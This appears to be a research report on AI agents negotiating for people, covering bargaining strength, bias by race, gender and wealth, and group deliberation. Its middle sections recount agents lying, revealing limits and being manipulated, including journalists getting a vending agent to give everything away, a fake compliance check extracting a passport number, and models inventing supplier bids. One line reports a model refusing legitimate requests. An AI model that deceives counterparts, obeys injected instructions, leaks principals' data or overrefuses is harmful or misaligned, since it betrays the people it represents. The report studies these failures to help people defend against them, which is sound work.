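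Models have also become better at recognising when to walk away. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that agents built on Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra sometimes treated their minimum price as a target and compromised on it. Repeating in the prompt that the minimum was absolute stopped this in all but rare cases. In TERMS-Bench two years later, 12 of the 13 models never agreed to an impossible deal, and the thirteenth did so once in 600 negotiations.

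That test needed only a comparison of two prices, but PieArena chose its models with a test that also involved a condition other than price. A buyer wanted a site with complete freedom over its use, and the seller would sell only if the current use continued. These conditions were incompatible, but the price limits overlapped, so an agent that considered only price would see room for a deal. Of 232 models, 83 agreed to a sale in at least one of six attempts. A second test, which required a complete and profitable agreement on several terms in every attempt, cut the remaining 149 to 20. PieArena's later results therefore describe a carefully selected group. A firm that picks a cheap model from a catalogue has no reason to expect the same results, and it should include at least one deal-breaker other than price in its own tests.

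Models have improved less clearly at avoiding slow and over-generous deals. Liang and Xu's strongest models took more rounds than the weakest, and the best agents in TERMS-Bench still won less than 70% of the available surplus. Claude Opus 4.6 earned more than any of the simple programs, but it was also among the models that lost most when the counterpart revealed its attitude in its messages.

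## Bargaining against a stronger or dishonest counterpart

An agent that does well against a copy of itself may do much worse against another company's model, as Qwen3-Max did. An agent can also bargain competently but rely on false facts from a dishonest counterpart, and it may eventually agree to a request if a person keeps asking.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides the best evidence on unequal agents, because the goods belonged to real people and Anthropic assigned the models at random. In December 2025, Claude briefly interviewed each of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office about what they would sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each agent then had $100 to spend and traded on the office chat system without consulting anyone.

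Anthropic ran four markets in parallel with the same employees and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of instead getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Employees met to exchange goods only for the deals from one all-Opus market, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

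For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference is roughly a fifth of the median price, $12. If the model made no difference, gaps this large would appear by chance in about 3% of experiments for sellers and 1.5% for buyers. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus represented the owner and $38 when Haiku did. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals. Anthropic warns that the estimates may be too high, since they cover only completed deals and Opus may have found better opportunities.

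Aggressive instructions had no such effect. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference was about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, which could also easily be chance. The participants chose their own instructions, so this part of the study was not randomised, and it was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

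### Why a satisfaction survey misses the loss

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku.

The loss is hard to notice because the person never sees the price a better agent would have negotiated. Someone who values a lamp at $20 is pleased to get it for $15, even if a better agent would have paid $12.50. Participants did see their results from all four markets before ranking them, but each market gave them a different set of purchases and sales, and getting the right lamp matters more than a few dollars. Satisfaction can even rise as the loss grows, as it often did for Takenami and colleagues' GPT-4o buyers.

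The average fairness rating may also hide Haiku's losses. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, Haiku's losses in each role would pull the average in opposite directions and cancel out. The rankings came from only 28 participants, so the true share who would prefer Opus's results could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The survey didn't detect a difference in satisfaction, but one could still exist.

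The participants were volunteers from a single company, trading with colleagues and using their employer's money. One told his agent that he wanted to seem nice and not a haggler. Strangers might exploit a weak agent more. Both models came from Anthropic and are now a year old, and Haiku's losses were hypothetical because the market with real trades used only Opus. The dollar figures are therefore a poor forecast for any other market. A firm can still copy the design, which revealed a loss that did not show up in the survey.

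### Weaker agents and broken budgets

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle with one another and with copies of themselves over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides knew the retail price, and the seller also knew an estimated wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

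The researchers measured the disadvantage of using a weaker agent by comparing 39 negotiations that ended in a deal whichever models were paired. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong model. The table shows four of the six unequal pairings.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Change in average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
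| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

Paying a 2% higher price cost the GPT-3.5 buyer half of its discount. The average price was about $1.4 million, so the last column mostly reflects expensive property.

Sellers had more to lose, because a 14% fall in price would cut profit by much more than 14% if the seller's costs stayed the same. If costs were 80% of the original price, the fall would remove about 70% of the profit. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), which summarises the study, describes the 14% as lost profit, as do the researchers, but the figure is the fall in price.

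Some agents also went over budget. Qwen2.5-7B did so 11.8% of the time, GPT-3.5 6.3%, and even OpenAI's o3, the best bargainer of the nine, 2.7%. In an example from Stanford HAI, an agent with a $500 budget bought an iPhone for $900, apparently because this was a discount from $1,000. An acceptance check would have blocked the purchase.

It would not have stopped buyers from overpaying within their budgets. Buyers with budgets above the retail price sometimes told the seller how much they had, although they were instructed not to unless necessary. The seller then quoted a price close to that figure, and the buyer paid more than the retail price. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid in this way. All nine models are from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates are out of date, but newer models still reveal their principals' limits.

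### Misleading messages that did not pay

In Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen's *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), five newer models each bargained with a copy of itself over cheap groceries: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price met or exceeded the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. In some runs, one side knew both sides' price limits, while the other knew only its own limit and a range containing its counterpart's.

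GPT-5.2 read the messages and scored the informed side's honesty about its own limit from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). The averages were between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. GPT-5.2 also scored the uninformed side's credulity from 0 (ignoring every claim) to 4 (complete trust), and the averages were between 2.3 and 2.7, slightly on the trusting side. In one negotiation, an Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one. A second judging model ranked the experiments in almost the same order but found outright lies more often, so the exact scores depend on the judge.

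Yet the uninformed agents, who heard the misleading claims, got the better deals. They took between 58% and 70% of the surplus on average, the opposite of what bargaining theory predicts. In about two thirds of runs, they opened with a price beyond the other side's true limit. The informed agents knew that a deal was possible and conceded more than when both sides had full information.

A dishonest counterpart can still do harm. The models played only against copies of themselves, which were poor at using an advantage. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own gains, with no reward for lying. It bargained harder, and its messages became less honest. In one version, the trained seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so an untrained buyer lost money on a typical deal. The researchers left tests with scripted liars and between different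 models to later work.

Seller agents may exaggerate without any such training. In *Toolflation* (2026), seller agents rewrote descriptions of software tools to attract buyer agents, and the descriptions became less accurate whichever model wrote them. Models with identical instructions and incentives differed about tenfold in how far their claims went beyond their own evidence.

### How a newsroom emptied a vending machine

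People can be harder to resist than other agents because they can keep trying new stories. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes Claudius, an agent that Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs set up in the newspaper's office. Claudius ordered stock, set prices and haggled with staff on the office chat. At first, it flatly refused to order a PlayStation.

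Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them, Katherine Long, used more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced two hours of free snacks. Her colleague Rob Barry then cited an invented company rule and demanded that it stop charging, and all prices dropped to zero. Claudius also bought the PlayStation after all, gave it away, and was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

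The second version had a newer model and a supervising agent. Long posted forged board minutes suspending the supervisor's authority. Claudius reported that they appeared fabricated, and the supervisor told it to get confirmation from named members of staff. But after the two agents discussed it further, the supervisor accepted the minutes and everything was free again. The agents had recognised the fraud, but nothing outside their conversation stopped them from changing the prices.

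Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals as its context window (the text a model can take into account at once) filled up. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the one its customers use. The journalists were trying to break the system, so the case doesn't show how often ordinary customers would succeed. But Yang and Nyarko cite a 2024 study in which people also easily exploited models through persistence and manipulative prompts.

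### Testing against strong models and scripted liars

Developers can test a bicycle buyer's agent against a scripted seller that will accept $40. In half of the runs, the seller falsely claims that someone else has offered $68. The difference in average price between the two halves shows how much the lie raises the price. A small increase may be sensible, since such claims are sometimes true, but an agent that always pays $10 more after hearing one gives every seller a reason to make up a competing offer.

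In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) ran the largest test of this kind, using SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the set of personal negotiations mentioned earlier. Each of 17 open-weight models faced a scripted counterpart that used seven approaches in the same situations. Liu counted a negotiation as faithful if the agent reached the right outcome, kept to its mandate and revealed nothing confidential. The best model was faithful in 75% of negotiations and the worst in 6%, compared with 92% for a simple program written for the test.

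| Counterpart's tactic | Change in faithful negotiations | Change in negotiations with a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction to the agent in a message | −12 points | +16 points |
| Refusing to move or consider evidence | −9 points | +3 points |
| Extreme opening offer and slow concessions | −7 points | +6 points |
| Pretext for obtaining private facts | −3 points | +4 points |
| False deadline | 0 points | +1 point |
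| Invented rule or policy | +1 point | 0 points |

The changes are measured against results with a cooperative counterpart. The most damaging tactic is prompt injection. In one example, the counterpart used a fake "compliance check" to instruct the agent to confirm its client's passport number and home address, and the agent supplied both.

Invented rules had no effect in Liu's test, although one had led to every price in the newsroom's machine being set to zero. Liu's negotiations lasted at most ten turns, and each counterpart stuck to one tactic. The journalists had weeks, and whenever one story failed they tried another. A short test with a single lie is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will handle a persistent liar. An agent that will deal with the public also needs to be tested in some very long conversations in which the liar keeps changing approach.

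*BazaarBench* (2026) provides more dishonest tactics to test. Its prompt for dishonest traders instructs them to list goods they don't own, exaggerate the condition of goods, and push buyers to confirm a purchase before the goods arrive. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a free simulated market in which testers can try fake credentials, psychological persuasion and prompt injection.

The test has to be repeated whenever the model changes, because newer models are sometimes easier to cheat. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in a simulated vending business, Claude Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". Opus 4.7 also negotiated suppliers down to about half the price Opus 4.8 accepted. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Opus 4.7's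 training had included exercises in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, which Anthropic removed because they had contributed to dishonest behaviour.

A strong model on the other side of a negotiation may itself lie. In a later run of the simulation, Claude Opus 5 made record profits while inventing supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

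### Checking claims outside the conversation

The newsroom's supervising agent was right to ask for confirmation, but it could later reverse that decision. A firmer safeguard would be for the software to block any change to a price or permission until someone confirms the claim through a channel the counterpart can't write to. In the bicycle sale, the agent might use the serial number to look up the bicycle model's age instead of relying on the seller's claim.

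A second agent is a poor substitute for an outside check. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a shop in Anthropic's office run by an AI agent, Claudius, with an AI supervisor that ran on the same model. The supervisor approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more, but Anthropic changed several things at once, so the contribution of each is uncertain.

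In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), which is closer to a controlled test, twelve buyer agents shopped for used cars among twelve sellers, some of which passed off bad cars as good ones. Buyers rated sellers after each purchase, and the dishonest sellers' ratings soon fell far below the others'. The buyers could see the ratings but did not use them consistently. When half of the sellers were dishonest, adding software around the buyer agents cut the dishonest sellers' share of revenue by about 30%, while the number of sales stayed about the same.

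A valid digital signature proves who made a claim, not whether the claim is true, but the two are easy to confuse. In *Standing, Not Truth* (2026), such a signature led a model to accept a false claim about a third party.

### Keeping the limit away from the part that talks

The models in Liu's study revealed their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, and all but one revealed it more often than they broke it. Liu measured the effect of disclosure by adding one sentence that stated the limit to an otherwise unchanged program. The program's average share of the best achievable gain fell from 0.70 to zero. The same sentence lowered two language models' shares by about 0.3 in negotiations that still ended in agreement. These are worst-case figures because the scripted counterpart exploited every disclosure, which real counterparts may not do.

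Telling the agent to keep the secret helps some models and harms others. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* tested seven rules, one of which told agents to treat the counterpart as a stranger whose claims they can't verify. Li and Shi found that these rules cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25% to 12% but raised GPT-5-mini's from 44% to 76%, mostly because that model refused legitimate requests. Liu added program code to one model to block unauthorised deals. The code stopped nearly all of them but had no effect on disclosures, because it didn't inspect the messages.

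A safer design keeps the limit in a separate program that chooses each offer. The language model receives only an instruction such as "offer $48", so it can't reveal the $70 limit no matter what the seller asks. Liu did not test this design.

The offers can still reveal the limit. Suppose the program closes half of the remaining distance to its $70 limit each time and bids $50, $60 and $65. The second increase is half of the first, so a seller can predict further increases of $2.50, $1.25 and so on, which would bring the bids ever closer to $70. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) tested adding random variation to the offers. This made a counterpart's guesses about the limit 43% to 50% less accurate, and 90.4% of negotiations still succeeded.

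### Comparing results with market prices

Principals may not notice that they are overpaying, so someone has to compare the prices they pay with an outside price. A person buying one bicycle can look up a few similar listings before approving the deal. This would expose a seller who had doubled the price, but not an overpayment of $2 or $3, because second-hand prices vary too much.

A firm can detect smaller losses by averaging over many purchases. Suppose its agent overpays by $2.45, as Haiku did, and individual prices typically vary by $8 around the market price. The firm would need about 85 purchases for a four-in-five chance of detecting the overpayment. It could also randomly assign similar purchases to two models, as Anthropic did, and compare their average prices. This works even without a reliable market price.

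Random assignment has thus revealed a weak agent in a market with real goods. The evidence for checking deals against market prices is less direct, because Zhang and colleagues put a reference price in the agents' prompts but did not test whether checking prices afterwards would reveal a weak agent. This check must also include failed negotiations, as in the random-ask test.

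## Testing whether terms change with a person's race, gender or wealth

An agent whose prices match the market on average may still charge some people more than others, and customers are unlikely to notice because each sees only one price.

Unequal terms can arise in three ways. An agent may advise its own principal differently, for example by telling a woman to ask for a lower salary than a man with the same record. It may treat the counterpart differently, for example by offering a seller less because of the seller's name. Or it may infer a person's identity or wealth from material that has nothing to do with the deal, such as an email about a pension, and act on that. (In group discussions, a member's apparent race or gender can also affect how far other models trust it.)

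In one example from Stanford Law School's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024), GPT-4 suggested that a buyer pay $150 for a used bicycle if the seller had a white-sounding name and $75 if the seller had a Black-sounding one.

### How to run a paired test

Researchers have long studied discrimination between people by sending messages that differ only in the sender's identity. Chicago Booth's *How your identity might shape your next negotiation* describes an experiment in which 3,000 people selling used cars received the same question about the price, with different signals of the buyer's race and sexuality. Each seller got only one version, because a person who saw two would notice. A model in a fresh session doesn't remember earlier sessions, so a tester can send it both versions and subtract one price from the other.

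In an invented example, a shop's agent sells electric bicycles for about $1,500. A tester sends it 1,000 pairs of messages that are identical except that one buyer has a woman's name and the other a man's. Buyers with women's names pay $12 more on average, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of $100. The standard error of the average is 100 ÷ √1,000, or $3.16, so the 95% interval is 12 ± 1.96 × 3.16, or about $5.80 to $18.20. The interval excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With the same average and standard deviation from only 100 pairs, the interval would run from about −$7.60 to $31.60, and the tester couldn't rule out equal treatment.

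This calculation treats the 1,000 pairs as independent. If the tester used only 20 pairs of names, 50 times each, and the true gap varied by about $25 from one pair of names to another, the interval would widen to roughly −$1 to $25. Using more names narrows the interval much more than repeating the same ones.

The tester should send the two messages in a pair in separate sessions. Rozado (2026) describes a study in which models favoured female candidates when comparing two résumés side by side, but came closer to equal treatment when judging each résumé alone. If an agent will compare several suppliers at once in real use, the tester should also run side-by-side comparisons.

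Varying only the names in a test is not enough either. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels such as "Black male", and found that the conclusions about bias depended on which of these the researchers used. Language is another cue. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, buyers and sellers that both ran on Qwen3.7 Flash reached agreement 12 to 15 percentage points more often in Korean than in English, whichever personality the buyer had. A paired test therefore has to count failed talks as well as compare the agreed terms.

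### Salary advice

The best evidence that models advise their own users differently depending on identity comes from salary negotiations. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus what opening salary a user should request for a job in Denver. For each job, the prompts differed only in a sentence such as "I am a Hispanic person". They ran every prompt 30 times and compared the answers for pairs of identities. Of 400 comparisons, 111 (27.8%) were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. In many of them, the models suggested substantially lower salaries for women than for men.

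The gaps grew when the researchers combined several characteristics. A "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. But "expatriate" and "refugee" may also suggest different work histories, so this test is less clean than one that changes only the user's gender.

Identity had almost no effect on how the same four models scored on a general knowledge test. When the prompt gave the model itself an identity, only 5 of 720 comparisons of its accuracy were significant. A firm therefore has to test the negotiation itself, because general tests can miss bias that appears there.

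*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) tested four versions of ChatGPT with 98,800 prompts each. The recommended salary varied with gender in all four, but the differences between versions, and between prompts written as the employee and as the employer, were larger.

Newer models still have the problem. For *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) registered their predictions, then collected 80,000 answers from four models about job candidates who were identical except for their first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men. The average gap was smallest with Llama 3.3 70B ($1,594) and largest with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($15,915), with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between.

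The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men, although the prompts included nothing about family or preferences. This may matter as much as the salary gap, because a candidate who never raises a term is unlikely to get it, just as the bicycle buyer could miss out on Saturday delivery. It is also harder to notice than a difference in job offers, because an employer can compare what it offers men and women, but a candidate never sees the advice others received.

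Born and colleagues used only stereotypically white names and American jobs, and they didn't measure whether people follow the advice. The direction of the gap also varies between studies. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), models that had to infer identity from the way users wrote recommended higher salaries for women than for men, and lower ones for applicants who weren't white. Such reversals may occur because training meant to remove a bias can overcorrect, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models*. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), a study of hiring with almost 1.5 million planned requests, notes that gaps vary in size and direction between models, tasks and prompts. A firm therefore can't assume it knows which group its agent will disadvantage.

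### Race and gender in simulated sales

There is much less evidence on whether agents bargain differently with different counterparts. In *Evaluating Fairness in LLM Negotiator Agents via Economic Games Using Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Khaki and Choi had GPT-4 Turbo play male and female buyers and sellers from four racial groups. Agents made more profit when they knew the other side's race and gender than when neither side knew the other's. According to OwnYourAI's summary of the paper, sellers with this information earned $1.03 more from Latino buyers than from white ones.

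The summary gives no margin of error for the $1.03, so it may be due to chance. An agent might also bargain differently after reading any personal detail about its counterpart, which weakens the comparison between informed and uninformed agents. A third condition in which the agent learned only an irrelevant detail, such as the buyer's favourite colour, would help separate this effect from a response to the specific information. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model now.

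*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no difference in a larger test of a newer system. The system, Jev, assigns probabilities to preset options instead of writing text. It chose an initial price for a car buyer from ten options between $28,750 and $30,895. The researchers used 125 names from six groups and collected 25,000 responses. When the prompt gave only a name, the average prices for the six groups were within $11 of one another. The only clear racial gap appeared when the prompt also stated the buyer's race and gender. Prices were then $12.30 lower for Black customers than for white ones.

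This is encouraging, but every customer in the test was a 30-year-old systems analyst at a bank who lived in an affluent part of Chicago and had arranged their own financing. With so much information about the customer's finances, Jev had little need to infer them from the name. GPT-4 was given much less information about the bicycle seller. Testers should therefore include short messages that reveal little apart from the name. Jev also chose a single price, so the result doesn't show how it would respond to counter-offers.

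### Wealth that an agent works out for itself

A personal agent with access to its user's email can infer that the user is rich without being told. In *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), 13 agents chose flights, health insurance or graduate programmes for invented users in 325,000 experiments. Eight of the agents systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users than for less wealthy users who had made the same request.

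The study covers purchases at fixed prices, with no haggling. Each agent recommended five of 200 options, so it could make its user pay more only by recommending more expensive ones. The 32 users, all called Alex, covered every combination of five characteristics: wealth, type of job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. In some runs the agents could look these up in a profile, and in others they could infer them from ten emails.

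The table shows how much more the recommended flights cost for wealthy users than for poorer ones, averaged over several kinds of request.

| What the agent could see | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile | $107 | $198 | $177 |
| Profile without job | $117 | $224 | $197 |
| Profile without finances | −$11 | $4 | $17 |
| Subject lines of emails only | $1 | −$2 | −$1 |
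| Any two emails | $68 | $248 | $175 |
| All ten emails | $23 | $59 | $91 |

Asking for the cheapest flight didn't always stop the agents from recommending more expensive ones to wealthy users. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poorer ones, a gap of $208. With GPT-5 and Opus 4.8, the gap was about $20. The agents rarely mentioned considering anything other than price. Setting an explicit limit of $200 worked better and nearly closed the gap for most of the stronger models, though a low limit also leaves less room for prices to differ.

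Partial access to the inbox was sometimes worse than full access. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails, it chose the two about money in 97% of runs. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that, with full access, reading more emails diluted the impression of wealth.

Hiding the wrong information could also widen the gap. When GPT-5.5 couldn't see users' jobs, its gap for health insurance rose from $122 to $171 a month. The researchers think the agents relied more on the financial information that remained. The study's design probably contributed, because it combined wealth and jobs in every possible way. Half of the wealthy users therefore had low-level jobs, and hiding the job removed a clue that contradicted their wealth. Most real people's jobs and finances are more consistent, so hiding the job might not have the same effect.

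The design also makes hiding financial information look more effective than it would be in practice. Every wealthy user was matched with a poorer one who had the same job, health, life events and neighbourhood. Once the agent couldn't see their finances, the two looked identical, so the gap had to be close to zero. A real person's job title and postcode would still give an agent a good idea of their wealth.

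### When a difference is a preference and when it is bias

A user who says that comfort matters more than price should get more expensive recommendations than one who doesn't. If a user asks for the cheapest flight and gets a more expensive one because of an email about investments, the agent has ignored its instructions. A plain request such as "find me a flight" is harder to judge. Wealthy people may well prefer better seats, and Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the more expensive recommendations made these users worse off.

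The same defence could be made for some of the career advice, since women may on average value flexible work more than men do. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group's average to someone who has expressed no preference is statistical discrimination, even if the average is correct. It also makes for poor advice. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men would put flexible hours ahead of pay. An advisor that went by gender would get the priority wrong for 40% of women and 40% of men, while one that asked each user would rarely be wrong. Preferences can also change with better information, and Born and colleagues cite research in which the difference between men's and women's preferences shrank once the long-term cost to their pay was clear.

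Lower salary targets are harder to defend, because few people want less money for the same job. If employers might react badly when a woman asks for more, the model should explain this risk and let her decide.

The terms an agent offers a counterpart should depend on evidence about the deal. A seller's agent may reasonably hold out for a higher price when a buyer says they need a bicycle urgently. The buyer's name is not evidence of this kind, and many countries forbid sellers to set prices by race, even if doing so would be profitable.

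### What reduces the gaps

Hiding counterparts' identities from the model is the most direct way to prevent it from treating them unequally. Software can replace each name with a label such as "Buyer 1" and restore it once the parties have agreed. This won't hide a person's dialect or language, so the tester should remove the names and then repeat the paired test, varying those cues instead.

People seeking advice have a different problem, because their assistant may already have a lot of information about them. Sorokovikova and colleagues warn that an assistant with a memory can draw on a user's gender or origin even when the question doesn't mention it. Users can ask in a session without memory and leave out personal details that don't affect the job. They can also ask the same question several times for a man and several times for a woman, then compare the answers.

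For purchases, the results of *Et Tu, Brute?* favour giving the agent no access to the inbox over giving it a few emails. If the principal only wants the lowest price, a few lines of ordinary code can find the cheapest option without any information about the principal.

Persona prompts are a weaker remedy. Khaki and Choi report that giving buyers an additional persona can reduce bias. According to OwnYourAI, the prompt told buyers to act desperate and beg, which raised their profit by $6.13 to $6.65, but disparities remained. If every buyer used such a prompt, they might all pay less while the gap between groups stayed the same. If only some groups used it, the remedy would depend on race or gender, and those buyers would have to beg for a fair price.

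The firm has to repeat the test when the model changes, whatever the remedy. The salary gap in Born and colleagues' study was ten times as large with one model as with another, and Geiger and colleagues found large differences between versions of ChatGPT. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that New York City's Local Law 144 already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

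Test questions also need new wording each time an audit is repeated. Jev answered a famous probability puzzle correctly all 500 times, but got a reworded version wrong all 500 times. A good result on published test questions may therefore not hold for a firm's own customers.

The firm should decide before testing how large a gap it will tolerate, because with enough pairs even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Jev's $12.30 gap is about 0.04% of the car's price. The $12 gap in the invented example is 0.8% of the electric bicycle's price, and every woman who shops there might be paying it.

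## Letting several models decide together

A firm that doesn't trust one model's judgment can ask several and act on their joint decision. For example, five agents might each read a different file on a supplier, discuss what they found and vote on whether to sign a contract. Such a group can draw on more facts than any one member has, and its members may catch one another's mistakes. In experiments, however, agents often fail to share facts that only they have, and they often make the same mistakes.

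### Getting every fact into the discussion

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for groups of models. In one task, four agents choose where to send evacuees. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels ready and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact the others don't: the river is already just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a huge fire is blocking that truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the driveway to North Hill.

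Across 15 models, agents answered correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. People also find these tasks hard. On three of them, people in groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion and 60.4% of the time when they had all the facts from the start. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% and 73.3% on the same three tasks.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar test of newer models, in which groups of four agents voted on two options, such as job candidates or properties. In 400 runs per model, groups built on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups built on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The shared facts pointed to the wrong option, and most groups did worse than the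 50% they would have scored by tossing a coin.

An agent may never mention a fact it holds, or may mention it and then drop it once the others seem to agree. To find out which happens, Li and colleagues had software add everything an agent knew to its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could evidently use the facts once they had them, so most of the lost accuracy came from facts that were never mentioned.

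Asking agents to share their facts worked less well than forcing them to. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents to share everything, accuracy on three tasks rose only to 46.7%. They also added an agent that summarised the discussion after every round, though it couldn't include facts that no agent had mentioned. This helped Gemini 2.5 Flash a good deal but GPT-4.1 only a little.

Some groups of agents share enough evidence to find the answer and still miss it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, measured how often groups shared enough evidence and how often they then found the answer. Groups of GPT-4o mini agents shared enough evidence more often than groups of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but used it less well. The reasoning models tended to share the facts that supported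 their own answer and withhold the ones that pointed elsewhere. Paliskara and colleagues' clinic teams also had trouble using evidence, since an agent often had all the relevant facts and still failed to book the patient.

Longer discussions and larger groups don't seem to help. GPT-4.1's accuracy on three HiddenBench tasks rose to 23.3% with 15 rounds of discussion and then fell to 13.3% with 20, although the samples were so small that the fall could be due to chance. Discussion added 35 percentage points to accuracy in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven. Groups of different sizes had different tasks, so size may not explain the whole difference.

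A fixed discussion procedure helped much more. In two opening rounds, each agent gave one or two facts that mattered to the decision and one reason the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 80%, and the accuracy of two Gemini models rose from below 20% to above 70%. Li and colleagues never told the agents that their information differed.

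Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, put a program in charge of who speaks. Before each turn, every agent reports its estimate of how likely each option is. The program uses these reports, along with estimates of how much the last message added or repeated, to choose whether to challenge the leading option, ask about a disagreement, request new evidence or bring in a quiet member. Challenges and questions about disagreement go to the agent whose view differs most from the group's, and requests for facts go to the agent that has spoken least. The program acts as a facilitator and doesn't answer the question itself.

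With simple fixed rules for choosing the next move, groups averaged 83% on HiddenBench tasks across 12 models, compared with 26% when the agents just took turns. For 11 of the 12 models, the rules did at least as well as giving every agent all the facts and holding a vote without discussion. The advantage over this fully informed vote was greatest for weak models. Alibaba's small Qwen3-1.7B scored 64% with the rules and 27% with the vote, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 100% and 95%.

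These figures call for caution, because Consilience may have been tested on only some of the tasks behind the comparison figures. HiddenBench has 65 tasks, but Consilience's scores are all multiples of 1/45, allowing for rounding. The full version also needs a lot of computation, because it simulates every possible next move before choosing one. The most useful part seems to need the least. When Babu and colleagues removed one kind of move at a time, accuracy fell most without the move that brings in a quiet member, and a few lines of code can count who has spoken least.

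### What makes an agent change its answer

To tell conformity from ordinary learning, it helps to ask whether the thing that moved the agent could have been evidence at all.

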